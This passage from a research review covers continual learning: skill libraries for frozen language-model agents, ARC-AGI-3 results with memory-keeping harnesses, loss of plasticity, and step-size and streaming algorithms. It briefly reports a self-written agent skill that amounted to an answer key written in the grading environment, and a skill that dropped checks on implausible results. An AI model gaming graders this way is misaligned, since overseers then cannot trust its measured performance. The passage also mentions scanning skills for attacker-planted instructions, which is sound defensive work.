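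Bobrin and colleagues tested only a few kinds of change, and they warn that random exploration might reveal too little in a more complex environment. Their method also has the same limits as FB on which rewards it can represent.

In a big world, it would be harder to tell whether a model failed because of its size, its data or its environment. No set of recordings could include every situation, so some data would be missing because of the world's size. Training in more environments would help with unfamiliar rules, but the same network would have to represent more. Bobrin and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of a network of fixed size can't fall as the number of training environments grows. Giving each environment its own region of vectors limits this effect if the network can treat the regions separately. The thesis raises a broader worry that these models may be trained to predict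 too much, since they estimate the visits from every state and action to every other state.

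## Language-model agents with frozen weights and skill libraries

Each frozen model in the previous section controls one kind of body or acts in one kind of room. A *language model*, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can attempt almost any task that people can put into words. Its weights usually stay frozen while people use it. By late 2026, agents built on such models could work out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. But an agent can store what it finds out in places other than its weights, so this result may not be strong evidence that an agent can stop learning.

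### Weights, context and library

The *context* is the text the model is working with, including its instructions, the user's messages and the results of its own actions. The model reads it before every step, so one new line can change what it does next. A *library* is a collection of files outside the model that the agent can read and perhaps add to. A program called a *harness* passes text to the model, carries out the actions the model chooses, and adds the results to the context.

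Suppose the delivery robot runs on a language model.

| Part | What the robot might keep there | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Doors with a flat plate usually open with a push | Until the developer trains a new version |
| Context | Door 4,312 didn't open with a push just now | Until the task ends or the harness cuts the text |
| Library | A file of all the doors tried so far | Until somebody changes the file |

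If the library is fixed too, the robot can learn about a door during one delivery but will have forgotten it by the next. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual state of deployed agents. Every run starts from the same weights and instructions, so an agent can solve a problem today and repeat its old mistakes tomorrow.

### How a skill library works

Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, is an early example. It kept its skills as programs, which it improved using the results of running them and stored after verifying that they worked. The weights of its language model never changed.

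Most of today's libraries contain written instructions. In the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic published as an open standard in December 2025, a skill is a folder with a text file that gives the skill's name, a short description and a procedure. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. The agent first sees only the names and descriptions, and opens a skill's full text if the skill looks relevant. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about two million of these skills in public and commercial collections, including some duplicates.

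A written skill becomes a policy only when a model reads it and acts on it, so the same file may help one agent and mislead another.

Chalef and colleagues describe a service that writes such skills automatically:

1. The harness records each attempt at a task, and an outside check, such as a set of software tests, establishes whether it succeeded.
2. A language model proposes a new skill or a change to an old one, and cites events in the records as evidence for each claim.
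3. Another model call checks the claims, while ordinary code checks that the cited events exist. Scanners look for private data and for instructions that an attacker may have planted.
4. An accepted skill enters the library as a new version.
5. When an agent searches the library, the service ranks skills by how well their descriptions match the agent's objective, multiplied by a weight for their track record.

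That weight is

(*k* × *n*/(*n* + 1) + *s*) / (*k* + *t*)

Here *n* is the number of separate successful attempts behind the skill, *t* is the number of later uses with a verified outcome, and *s* is how many of those succeeded. The constant *k* sets how much the original evidence counts. If *k* is 4, a skill based on one success starts at 0.5. Four successful uses would raise it to 0.75, and four failures would lower it to 0.25.

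This weight converges instead of tracking changes. After 96 successes in 96 uses, it is 0.98, and if the procedure then stops working, ten failures in a row lower it only to 0.89. The service can respond faster by patching a skill that new evidence contradicts or withdrawing it from search until the conflict is resolved.

### Skills compiled from successful runs

Chalef and colleagues work for Zep AI, the company that sells this service. In their main experiments, the strong model Claude Opus 5.5 attempted every task in three sets of simulated office work. The service compiled skills from Opus's successful runs, and the researchers then froze the library. Three cheaper models attempted the same tasks with and without the library, at two or three levels of reasoning effort. The library raised the pass rate in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points.

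In one set, the agent serves a bank's customers. The gain there depended heavily on whether the teacher had been able to do the task.

| Teacher's result in four attempts | Number of tasks | Average gain from the library (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every time | 40 | +17.0 |
| Passed one to three times | 27 | +5.0 |
| Never passed | 30 | +0.6 |

The last figure is too small to distinguish from zero. At least in this set, the frozen library covered the tasks it came from and almost nothing beyond them. Some of the gain may also come from plain facts in the skills. Several of the bank's tools have names ending in a number that an agent can't guess, and the skills included those names. As with the coin-toss doors, an agent has to be told the names or find them out.

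Chalef and colleagues say the main experiments measure how well an agent repeats known tasks and do not test transfer to new ones. The clearest evidence of transfer comes from a smaller experiment with a text game about household chores. The service compiled 22 skills from a small model's own runs, and the same model then used them on the same six types of chore in rooms it had not seen in training. With the skills, its success rate rose from 42.8% to 75.4% when every prompt contained the same worked example, and from 74.6% to 82.8% when the example matched the type of chore.

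Another research group had trained the weights of the same small model on the model's own runs over several rounds, and reported that its score rose from 62.9% to 76.6%. The comparison is rough because Chalef and colleagues had to rebuild the test from that group's paper, and the starting scores differ. Still, the 22 text files seem to have improved the score about as much as several rounds of training.

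Listing a library's skills also lengthens the model's input. In one set of short tasks, the researchers put an index of all 62 skills, with their names and descriptions, into the model's instructions. This added about 2,300 *tokens* (the small pieces of text a model reads) to every call, and token use per completed task rose in seven of nine comparisons. On the longer banking tasks it fell in all eight, by 7% to 45%, probably because the skills saved more tokens by reducing the number of steps than the index added. At about 37 tokens per skill, an index of 34,000 skills would add well over a million tokens to each call. A large library therefore needs a search engine, and Zep's commercial service uses one.

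### Human-written and self-written skills

Li and colleagues' benchmark is a test independent of Zep. It has 87 tasks from eight fields, including natural science, finance and cybersecurity, and most would take a human specialist at least an hour. Each task runs in a sealed software environment, and a fixed program checks whether the agent passed. The researchers tested 18 model-harness combinations three times on each task, with and without human-written skills. These skills had to contain expertise for a whole class of problems rather than the answer to one.

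Human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. For three combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills, then had a fresh session attempt the task with only those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
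| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a much smaller deficit, 1.3 points, on an earlier version of the benchmark, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The results with self-written skills don't show that agents can't learn from experience, because these agents had very little experience to learn from. They were instructed to study the task without solving it, and they had no outside check on whether their advice worked. In a sample of runs that Li and colleagues examined, many agents never opened the skills they had been given. In other runs, writing the skills took effort away from the task, or the agent trusted bad advice. For a task on reading vital signs from radar, the self-written skill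 replaced several checks with a single script that didn't flag its own implausible results. The clearest success was a skill that amounted to an answer key, since the agent had written it in the environment where it would be graded.

Zep's skills came from attempts, mostly by a stronger model, that an outside check had confirmed. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but together they suggest that a library improves an agent when it records what that agent or another has found to work.

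The average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than a typical user would see, because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even so, agents did slightly worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, for instance because a skill prescribed a complicated method where a simple one would have worked.

### When nobody has written the right skill

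The more important test of a fixed library is a task its writers did not anticipate. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 34,198 public skills and ran 84 tasks from the same benchmark under increasingly realistic conditions. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Skills available | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Those written for the task, with an order to read them | 55.4% |
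| Those written for the task, to read or ignore | 51.2% |
| The same, mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| The whole library, including those written for the task | 40.1% |
| The whole library, without those written for the task | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Providing the right skills raised scores by 15.8 points, but providing a general library of 34,000 other skills raised them by only 3.0. Two weaker models did slightly worse with the general library than with no skills, apparently because poorly matched skills distracted them.

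Much of the loss occurred even when the right skills were in the library. The best search method put only about two-thirds of them among its top five results, and the agent often ignored skills it did have. Being able to combine skills to cover more tasks helps little if the agent can't find the ones it needs, a problem the first section raised for selectors of policies.

Liu and colleagues also let the agent try the task and then rewrite the skills it had found. This raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the library included the right skills. When the library lacked them, the pass rate barely changed, going from 38.4% to 37.9%. They conclude that rewriting amplifies useful knowledge already in the library rather than creating it.

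They are also more critical of the benchmark than its makers are. They point out that the skills supplied for a flooding task name the data source, the exact address of the flood thresholds and the code for counting flood days, which almost spells out the solution. If they are right, the 3.0 points are the better guide to how a fixed library handles new work. But that figure doesn't apply to every benchmark. On a separate set of 89 command-line tasks, for which nobody had written special skills, the retrieved skills were more relevant, and the same library raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 61.4%, and to 65.5% with rewriting.

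### New games and frozen weights

Some agents now do very well on new tasks without any written skills. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *Schema* (2026) describes the games as grids of 64 by 64 cells, with later levels that recombine the rules of earlier ones. The foundation has made 25 games public and keeps another 110 private for testing and competitions.

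The score depends on how many actions the player takes, including those spent exploring. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the score for a level is the baseline divided by the player's number of actions, then squared. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25%. An agent that beats the baseline can score at most 115% on a level, and later levels count for more. The measure is demanding, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

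At the launch, the best language models scored under 1%. The scores of OpenAI's models then rose quickly.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The 70.3% figure comes from ARC Prize, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

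The adapted setup gave the model memory. OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest text once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI reran the public games, this time keeping the model's reasoning from step to step and summarising the text when it grew too long. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output as before.

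The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing scores both with and without such settings. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup adds retained reasoning and summaries. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two setups at six reasoning-effort settings. At low effort, the model scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the adapted one. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%, and in the adapted setup it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

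The weights were the same in both setups, so the difference came from what the model could carry from one step to the next. The model recorded what it had learned in its notes, using its own shorthand for objects, controls and plans. In a separate setup where it could run code, it also built a small library of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

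This is the strongest evidence against the view that an agent has to change its weights to master something new, but it has three limits. First, the hidden games are new to the model, but a developer could have trained it on similar games. Second, the rise from under 1% to 70.3% occurred across a series of models with different weights. Third, the games are small. ARC Prize says that their rules are deterministic, their goals are closed-ended, and they do not represent the complexity of the real world. A game's rules fit into a page of notes, and the agent never needs them again once the game is over. The benchmark shows that a frozen model can learn a small unfamiliar world, but not that its context would be enough for a large world it never leaves.

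### Sutton and Javed on context

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sonya Huang suggested that today's assistants already learn from experience, since they store memories about their users and pick things up within a conversation. Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." He found it strange to expect PhD-level expertise from a system that no longer learns. In his view, a language model forms and organises a huge number of new concepts during training, all through changes to its weights, and an agent should be able to keep doing that.

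Javed has no objection to any amount of training before release, and he agreed that context changes the model's state and therefore what it does next. But he said the model had already learned in training how to respond to such a change. Huang then proposed keeping general skills in the weights and personal details in the context. Javed replied that context could hold some of what an agent learns, "but you still need to be able to update the weights."

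Javed said that, as he understood it, the coding company Cursor gathers data from many users of its autocomplete model and then updates the weights in one batch. He counted this as continual learning but thought it inefficient, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

Javed and Sutton also gave an example of knowledge that can't be written down as a skill. A teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but not how to move the muscles that pronounce it. Javed said that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, he would make a different sound, so each speaker has to find the right movements alone. This is a good objection to relying on text files, but not to freezing weights. Rotation-FB, for example, adjusted to unfamiliar walls and winds with its weights fixed.

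### Adaptation without new weights

Javed is right that the model has already learned how to respond to new context, but that doesn't mean it isn't learning. In the two-room example, an agent that copied the last signal was both following a fixed rule and tracking. A language model that works out a game is a much richer case of the same thing. Its weights contain a fixed method of learning, and its context contains what it has learned so far.

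The big world hypothesis leaves open where an agent stores its revised approximations, so learning in context can be read as an example of the adaptation it requires. Results on ARC-AGI-3 support this reading, since the same weights did far worse when the harness discarded most of what the model had worked out. An agent would count against the hypothesis only if it did well in a large world without carrying forward anything it learned there.

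Sutton makes the stronger claim that the weights must change. The evidence is against this for short tasks with simple rules, but the question is still open for longer tasks. In the city of coin-toss doors, a frozen model could record every door in a 125-kilobyte file and look each one up by its number, so changing the weights would add nothing. But most experiences aren't numbered, so an agent with a new customer complaint has to recognise which of its thousands of notes are relevant. Liu and colleagues found that strong models often fail to do this.

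Knowledge in a model's weights can influence every step without a search, whereas text in the context takes up room and text in a library has to be found first. But people can read text, correct it and move it to another model, and adding a file doesn't overwrite the others. Changing the weights after each new example can damage what the model already knew, the problem Sutton and Javed's learning algorithms are meant to solve.

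A fair test would give two copies of a model the same job for several months, with the same limits on computation and storage. One copy would keep its weights fixed and write to a skill library, while the other would update its weights. The job would have to involve more experience than fits in the context window, and lessons that are hard to look up by name. The experiment with household chores is a small step toward such a test, but its six types of chore need only a few pages of instructions.

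## Learning methods for agents with limited resources

Comparing a frozen model with one that keeps changing its weights requires a training method that still works after months of use, and standard methods often don't. Sutton, Javed and their colleagues, many of them at the University of Alberta, are developing methods for an agent that learns at every step with a small, fixed amount of memory and computation. They have good evidence for several parts of this approach, mostly from small networks, but none yet for the complete system.

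### Networks that stop learning

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary networks on thousands of tasks in a row. In the main experiment, each task was to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, in small photographs. The researchers trained the network on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, then tested it on 200 others and moved on to the next pair. The 1,000 kinds of object make about half a million pairs, and later pairs are no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score means the network is getting worse at learning.

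On the early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network at any of the step sizes shown, and sometimes worse.

In another experiment, an ant-like simulated robot learned to walk with PPO, the same standard algorithm that got steadily worse in *Forager*. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The robot did well until the first change, then kept getting worse. It also failed when the friction stayed constant. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Researchers typically stop such experiments at 3 million steps, too early to see the collapse.

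A third experiment added five new kinds of image at a time and compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same images. Earlier training helped up to about 40 kinds, but by 100 kinds the network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch. The early benefit fits the common experience that a trained network adapts well to one or two further tasks.

Some of the damage can be measured inside the network. In ReLU networks, which set negative values to zero, a unit can end up outputting zero for every input. The gradient for its incoming weights is then zero too, so gradient descent can't change them and the unit stays dead. In a test with shuffled images of digits, up to a quarter of the units died over 800 tasks. The weights also grew, and the units became more alike. These changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity, because dropout, a common training technique,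 made it worse without making any of the three measures worse.

### Continual backpropagation

A new network learns well, and it differs from an old one only in its weights, which are small and random. Ordinary training introduces this randomness only at the start. Dohare and colleagues propose *continual backpropagation*, which keeps adding a little randomness throughout training by replacing the least useful units.

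The algorithm keeps a running score for each unit:

utility ← 0.99 × utility + 0.01 × |output| × (total size of its outgoing weights)

If a unit usually outputs 0.5 and the sizes of its outgoing weights add up to 2, its utility settles at 1. If the unit then dies, its utility shrinks by 1% per step, to 0.37 after 100 steps and almost nothing after 1,000.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The network makes its prediction, and gradient descent adjusts the weights as usual.
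2. The algorithm adds 1 to every unit's age and updates its utility.
3. In each layer, it counts the units above a minimum age, multiplies that number by a small *replacement rate*, and adds the result to a counter.
4. When the counter passes 1, the algorithm picks the least useful of these units. It gives the unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero, and takes 1 off the counter.

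With 512 units in a layer and a replacement rate of 1 in 100,000, the method replaces about one unit every 200 steps. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it has no effect on the network's output at first. Gradient descent then strengthens its connections if that reduces the error, and the unit can't be replaced until it reaches the minimum age.

Continual backpropagation gave the best results on the photographs and removed the 5% deficit in the third experiment. On the 5,000th pair of photographs, it reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the images, while a new network needed about 125. Its final accuracy was only slightly better than the new network's, so the earlier learning mainly made training faster.

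The evidence for continual backpropagation is weaker than the evidence for the problem it addresses. L2 regularization, a simple penalty on large weights, also kept networks learning for at least 5,000 pairs of photographs. In the robot experiments, the researchers combined the two methods because continual backpropagation alone was very sensitive to its settings. The algorithm also does nothing to prevent forgetting. A unit's utility depends only on current data, so the algorithm may replace a unit that was essential earlier and will be again.

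### Larger networks and gentler changes

Dohare and colleagues didn't test large language models, because a single training run can cost millions of dollars. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested small language models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters. Hernandez-Garcia also co-wrote the 2024 paper. The researchers trained the models on 5 billion tokens in each of eight languages, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how fast it learned, and threw the copy away.

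At first, most of the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese, but eventually every model got worse. The effects were small. The 314-million-parameter model's score, for instance, had improved by a little over 1.5% before it began to decline. The decline started later in larger models, roughly according to

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.83

where *P* is the number of parameters, leaving out the table that represents individual tokens, and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with seven billion, after about 9 trillion, though both sizes are well beyond what the researchers tested.

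Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that size alone won't solve the problem. That is right for an agent meant to learn forever, but a model that a company replaces every year may never start to decline.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that the usual tests exaggerate loss of plasticity by switching tasks abruptly. In one of their tests, a small network had to memorise random labels for images of digits. Its accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks when all the labels changed at once, but stayed close to perfect when the old labels blended into the new ones in 50 small steps. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that gradient descent can follow a good solution if the solution moves only a little at a time.

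Abrupt change is clearly not the only cause. The ant-like robot lost its ability to walk on an unchanging floor, and three of the language models also got worse at learning when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. Dohare and colleagues also tested a small version of a big world, in which a network with five hidden units was trained to imitate one with 100 while the inputs changed one bit at a time. The smaller network's error fell at first and then rose, whichever type of unit they used.

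Liu and Mou suggest blending tasks artificially when the real change is sudden. The agent then needs saved examples of the old task, and it has to act in the new situation during the blending.

It is also unclear how well continual backpropagation works in other networks. Liu and Mou tested a related method that resets inactive units and found that it helped somewhat on images but did poorly on language tasks. In the multilingual experiment, the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity of the three that the researchers examined closely, yet its share of nearly inactive units stopped growing after the fifth cycle. Replacing such units may therefore fail to prevent much of the plasticity loss in language models, though neither study tested continual backpropagation itself.

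*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tried it on simulated robots, where it generally failed to improve on TD3, the standard algorithm it was added to. The researchers concluded that their agents' main problem was keeping what they had learned. This doesn't contradict the 2024 results, because TD3 trains on a large store of past experience. Dohare and colleagues had already said that such a store can hide loss of plasticity, and that this loss matters most for agents with little or no stored data.

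### A step size for every weight

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His proposed cure combines continual backpropagation with a separate step size for each weight, which the agent learns as it goes. Most of these step sizes would become tiny, so a new example would change a few weights and leave the rest nearly untouched.

Sutton published a method of this kind, IDBD, in 1992. *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019) gives a version for predicting returns, which reduces to the following when the agent predicts an immediate signal. The prediction is a weighted sum of inputs *x*ᵢ with weights *w*ᵢ. After each example, the agent computes its error, the true value minus the prediction, and makes these changes in order:

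βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ × error × *x*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ

αᵢ ← e^βᵢ

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ + αᵢ × error × *x*ᵢ

*h*ᵢ ← *h*ᵢ × (1 − αᵢ*x*ᵢ²) + αᵢ × error × *x*ᵢ

The bracketed term in the last line is set to zero if it is negative. αᵢ is the step size, which the exponential keeps positive, and *h*ᵢ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight. If the latest error pushes the weight in the same direction as those changes, the earlier steps were evidently too small, so the first line raises the step size. It lowers the step size if the push is in the opposite direction. θ sets how fast the step size adapts.

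Suppose the delivery robot predicts how many minutes late it will be. One input is 1 if the lift is out of order. The other is 1 if a lamp in the corridor is on and −1 if it is off. On four deliveries in a row, the lift is out of order and the robot is one minute late, while the lamp happens to alternate between on and off. Both weights start at 0 with a step size of 0.1, and θ is 1, which is large enough to make the effect visible.

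| Delivery | Lamp | Error | Step size for the lift | Step size for the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | Off | 1.00 | 0.111 | 0.090 |
| 3 | On | 0.78 | 0.129 | 0.091 |
| 4 | Off | 0.77 | 0.159 | 0.086 |

The lift's step size grows because every error pushes its weight up, while the lamp's shrinks because the errors push its weight alternately up and down. Through these changes in step size, the robot begins to learn which input is worth learning about. After four deliveries, the weights are 0.43 for the lift and 0.01 for the lamp.

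This should reduce forgetting, but calling it "totally curable" seems too strong. The record *h*ᵢ is proportional to the step size, so a step size that has become tiny is slow to grow again when the world changes. And if two situations require different values of the same weight, as in the two-room example, no step size lets the agent remember both.

The results so far are good but modest in scale. *TIDBD* (2018), an earlier paper on the version that predicts returns, reports that the method beat standard ones, including on a prediction task with a real robot. *SwiftTD* (Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton, 2024) added a limit on how much the agent can learn from one example. *Swift-Sarsa* (Javed and Sutton, 2025) reports that SwiftTD predicted more accurately than two standard methods on tasks taken from Atari games, and worked well across a range of settings. It also extends SwiftTD from predicting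 to choosing actions and introduces a benchmark in which very few of the inputs matter. But Swift-Sarsa is still a linear method, while Sutton's proposed solution requires learned step sizes throughout a deep network and a steady supply of new units. He described combining the two as work for the next couple of years.

### Learning from one observation at a time

Many reinforcement learning programs keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience from which they draw random batches for training. Batches average out the noise in single examples, and the program can use each example many times. A *streaming* agent instead learns from each observation once, as it arrives, and then discards it. This suits a small agent, but deep networks often fail when they learn this way. Elsayed and colleagues named this problem the "stream barrier" in 2024 and introduced StreamX, a family of algorithms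 that overcame it.

Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of the trouble to the step size. The same change in the weights can have a small effect on one prediction and a large effect on another. Suppose a prediction is a weighted sum of two inputs and the step size is 0.1. Each update changes the prediction by 0.1 × (*x*₁² + *x*₂²) times the error. If the inputs are 1 and 2, the update removes half the error. If they are 3 and 4, the prediction moves by two and a half times the error, so it overshoots the target and ends up further away than it started.

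Their solution is to decide first what the update should achieve, such as removing half the error, and then work out the step size:

step size = η / (sum of the squared gradients)

η is the share of the error to remove, and the gradients measure how sensitive the prediction is to each weight. In the example, η = 0.5 gives step sizes of 0.1 and 0.02, and both updates remove half the error. The formula is approximate in a deep network, but in three of the robot tasks the actual change was almost always within about 12% of the intended one. For the policy, each update is meant to change the probability of the action just taken by about 5% on average, and by more if the action turned out unusually well or badly. By keeping a fading record of recent gradients, the agent can also use one surprising reward to correct a series of earlier predictions.

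The experiments tested this on simulated robots, using small networks with two layers of 128 units, in 30 runs of 5 million steps. The table compares the paper's agent with StreamAC, the StreamX agent for such tasks. The last two columns show the results without a step that rescales the rewards.

| Robot | Intentional updates | StreamAC | Intentional updates, no rescaling | StreamAC, no rescaling |
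|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,513 | 4,898 | 5,423 | 558 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,064 | 4,830 | 3,986 | 573 |
| Hopper | 2,254 | 2,113 | 2,094 | 295 |
| Humanoid | 6,227 | 4,920 | 5,534 | 1,011 |

The improvement in the standard setup is moderate. The robustness is more impressive, since an agent learning in an unfamiliar place can't count on someone having adjusted the rewards beforehand. It isn't complete, though, as the humanoid's score fell to 718 without observation normalisation.

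In several environments, the new agent also closed most of the gap to methods that use a replay buffer, and it was competitive with them on Atari games. It ran on a single CPU. One update of SAC, a standard method with a buffer, needs more than 100 times as many arithmetic operations. Amii lists the paper as accepted at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

Sharifnassab and colleagues point out a flaw in the policy update, which can favour the worse of two actions. Suppose the actions have advantages of 2 and 1, and their squared gradients sum to 4 and 1 respectively. Dividing each advantage by the corresponding sum gives 0.5 and 1, so the update favours the second action even though its advantage is smaller. They saw no harm from this in their experiments, but they would prefer a step size that doesn't depend on the action.

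These robots and games are all standard problems with fixed rules. The results show that an agent can learn well with very little computation and no stored data, but they provide little evidence about whether such an agent would cover tasks that a frozen one misses.

### Making and discarding skills

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out 12 steps towards an agent that invents its own skills and replaces those that turn out not to help, instead of keeping a fixed set. The first step covers learned step sizes, and the second covers finding new features, as continual backpropagation does. Steps 10 and 11 cover skills.

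In step 10, the agent works through a sequence they call STOMP, for subtask, option, model and planning:

1. The agent picks a feature of its situation that has proved important, such as "at the door".
2. It sets itself the *subtask* of ending up where that feature is high.
3. It learns an *option* for the subtask.
4. It learns a *model* of the option, which predicts where the option will end and how much reward the agent will collect on the way.
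5. It *plans* with these models, comparing whole options in its head instead of single moves.

The subtasks are *reward-respecting*, meaning the ordinary reward still counts while the agent pursues them. Suppose the robot gives itself a bonus of 5 for reaching the door, and each step on the wet patch has a reward of -1. The short route crosses two wet cells and the long one stays dry. Ignoring discounting, the short route's total is 3 and the long one's is 5, so the robot learns the dry route. If the subtask were only to reach the door as fast as possible, the robot would learn the wet route, which is less likely to be useful in a plan.

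Step 11, the Oak architecture (also written OaK), adds a way to discard parts that aren't useful. The agent tracks how useful each feature, subtask, option and model is. If a model never helps with planning, the agent deletes it along with its option and subtask, and uses the space for a new feature. The plan also includes an option keyboard like the one Barreto and colleagues developed, but its keys would change as the features do.

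An agent doesn't need to store a skill for every possible loss or injury if it can make the skill when it needs it. But making a skill takes time, and judging skills by how often they help is risky, because an option for leaving the building in a fire would look useless until there was a fire. Dohare and colleagues suggested a longer-term measure of usefulness for units, and skills would need something similar.

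Sutton and colleagues present all this as a plan and report no experiments. They describe the last steps as less concrete and likely to change. In the 2026 interview, Sutton said that no system in the field had learned a model and then planned with it, but DeepMind's MuZero did both in board games and Atari. Javed's narrower claim, that no agent has done this with abstractions it discovered itself, is more accurate. It also means that the central part of the Oak architecture is still untested as a whole.

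### Scale, retraining and pooled updates

The most obvious objection to the programme is that its experiments are small. Dohare and colleagues' third experiment used an 18-layer network of a type that has about 11 million parameters, and the streaming robots' networks were far smaller. Oak Lab's goal is a trillion-parameter model that learns continually on 20 watts.

Javed conceded that this is impossible today, because just storing a trillion parameters would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton reasoned that if computers become twice as efficient every 18 months, they will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so doing it with 2,000 watts now would be enough. Javed thinks the right algorithms could do better, but neither pointed to a system that comes close.

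They also can't easily add their methods to the models that people already use. Javed said that a developer would have to train a new foundation model from scratch, because the algorithms learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge. An existing model has no learned step sizes to indicate which weights should stay the same when it learns from a new example. He expects results to get worse before they get better, and thinks that the big labs are too tied to their products to accept that. He may be right about the labs, but people could use the same argument to excuse poor results for a long time, so it would help to know what result, and by when, would count against the approach.

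Companies use a cruder form of continual learning that works, the pooled updates that Javed described at Cursor. He thought Cursor's Composer model was also being updated. Pooling limits the damage that training on a single example can do, because the patterns shared across a large batch outweigh the peculiarities of any one example.

Javed replied that most applications don't have many users whose data can be pooled. A robot in one home, for example, has a single stream of experience. Even when there are many users, his objection about competing with other users' data still applies. If 100,000 others want the opposite of what one user wants, a pooled update will favor them.

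This reply is convincing for robots but less so for software. A coding assistant can follow Huang's proposal, using pooled updates for general skills and context for each user's preferences. Javed and Sutton's methods would be most valuable where neither pooled updates nor context works, for example when a worn motor requires a slightly different movement that nobody can put into words. Huang also asked whether changing a small number of weights might be enough, and Sutton didn't answer directly. A small set of private weights for each user or robot would be a natural alternative to Javed and Sutton's approach, but they didn't compare the two.

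### Equal memory and computation

Whether these methods are better depends partly on what a comparison holds equal. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two Atari-playing agents given the same budget of 40 million decisions. DQN makes 12 decisions per second of play. Compute DQN could repeat an action for up to eight times as long and received a small penalty for each decision. It learned to make 3.6 decisions per second on average and scored higher than DQN on 75% of the games.

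Compute DQN decided less often, so it played about three times as much of each game for the same number of decisions. A test with equal playing time would have given it about a third as many chances to learn. Orenstein and colleagues found no sign that the extra play explained its scores. Comparing agents over the same number of decisions makes sense if computation is scarce, but if experience is scarce, it makes more sense to give them equal playing time.

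The same issue affects the comparison between streaming agents and SAC. The robot experiments compared the agents after the same number of environment steps. With equal computation, the streaming agent could have taken 100 times as many steps. A real robot can't make its environment run faster, so it would have to use the extra computation for a larger network, and nobody has shown that intentional updates still work at that size.

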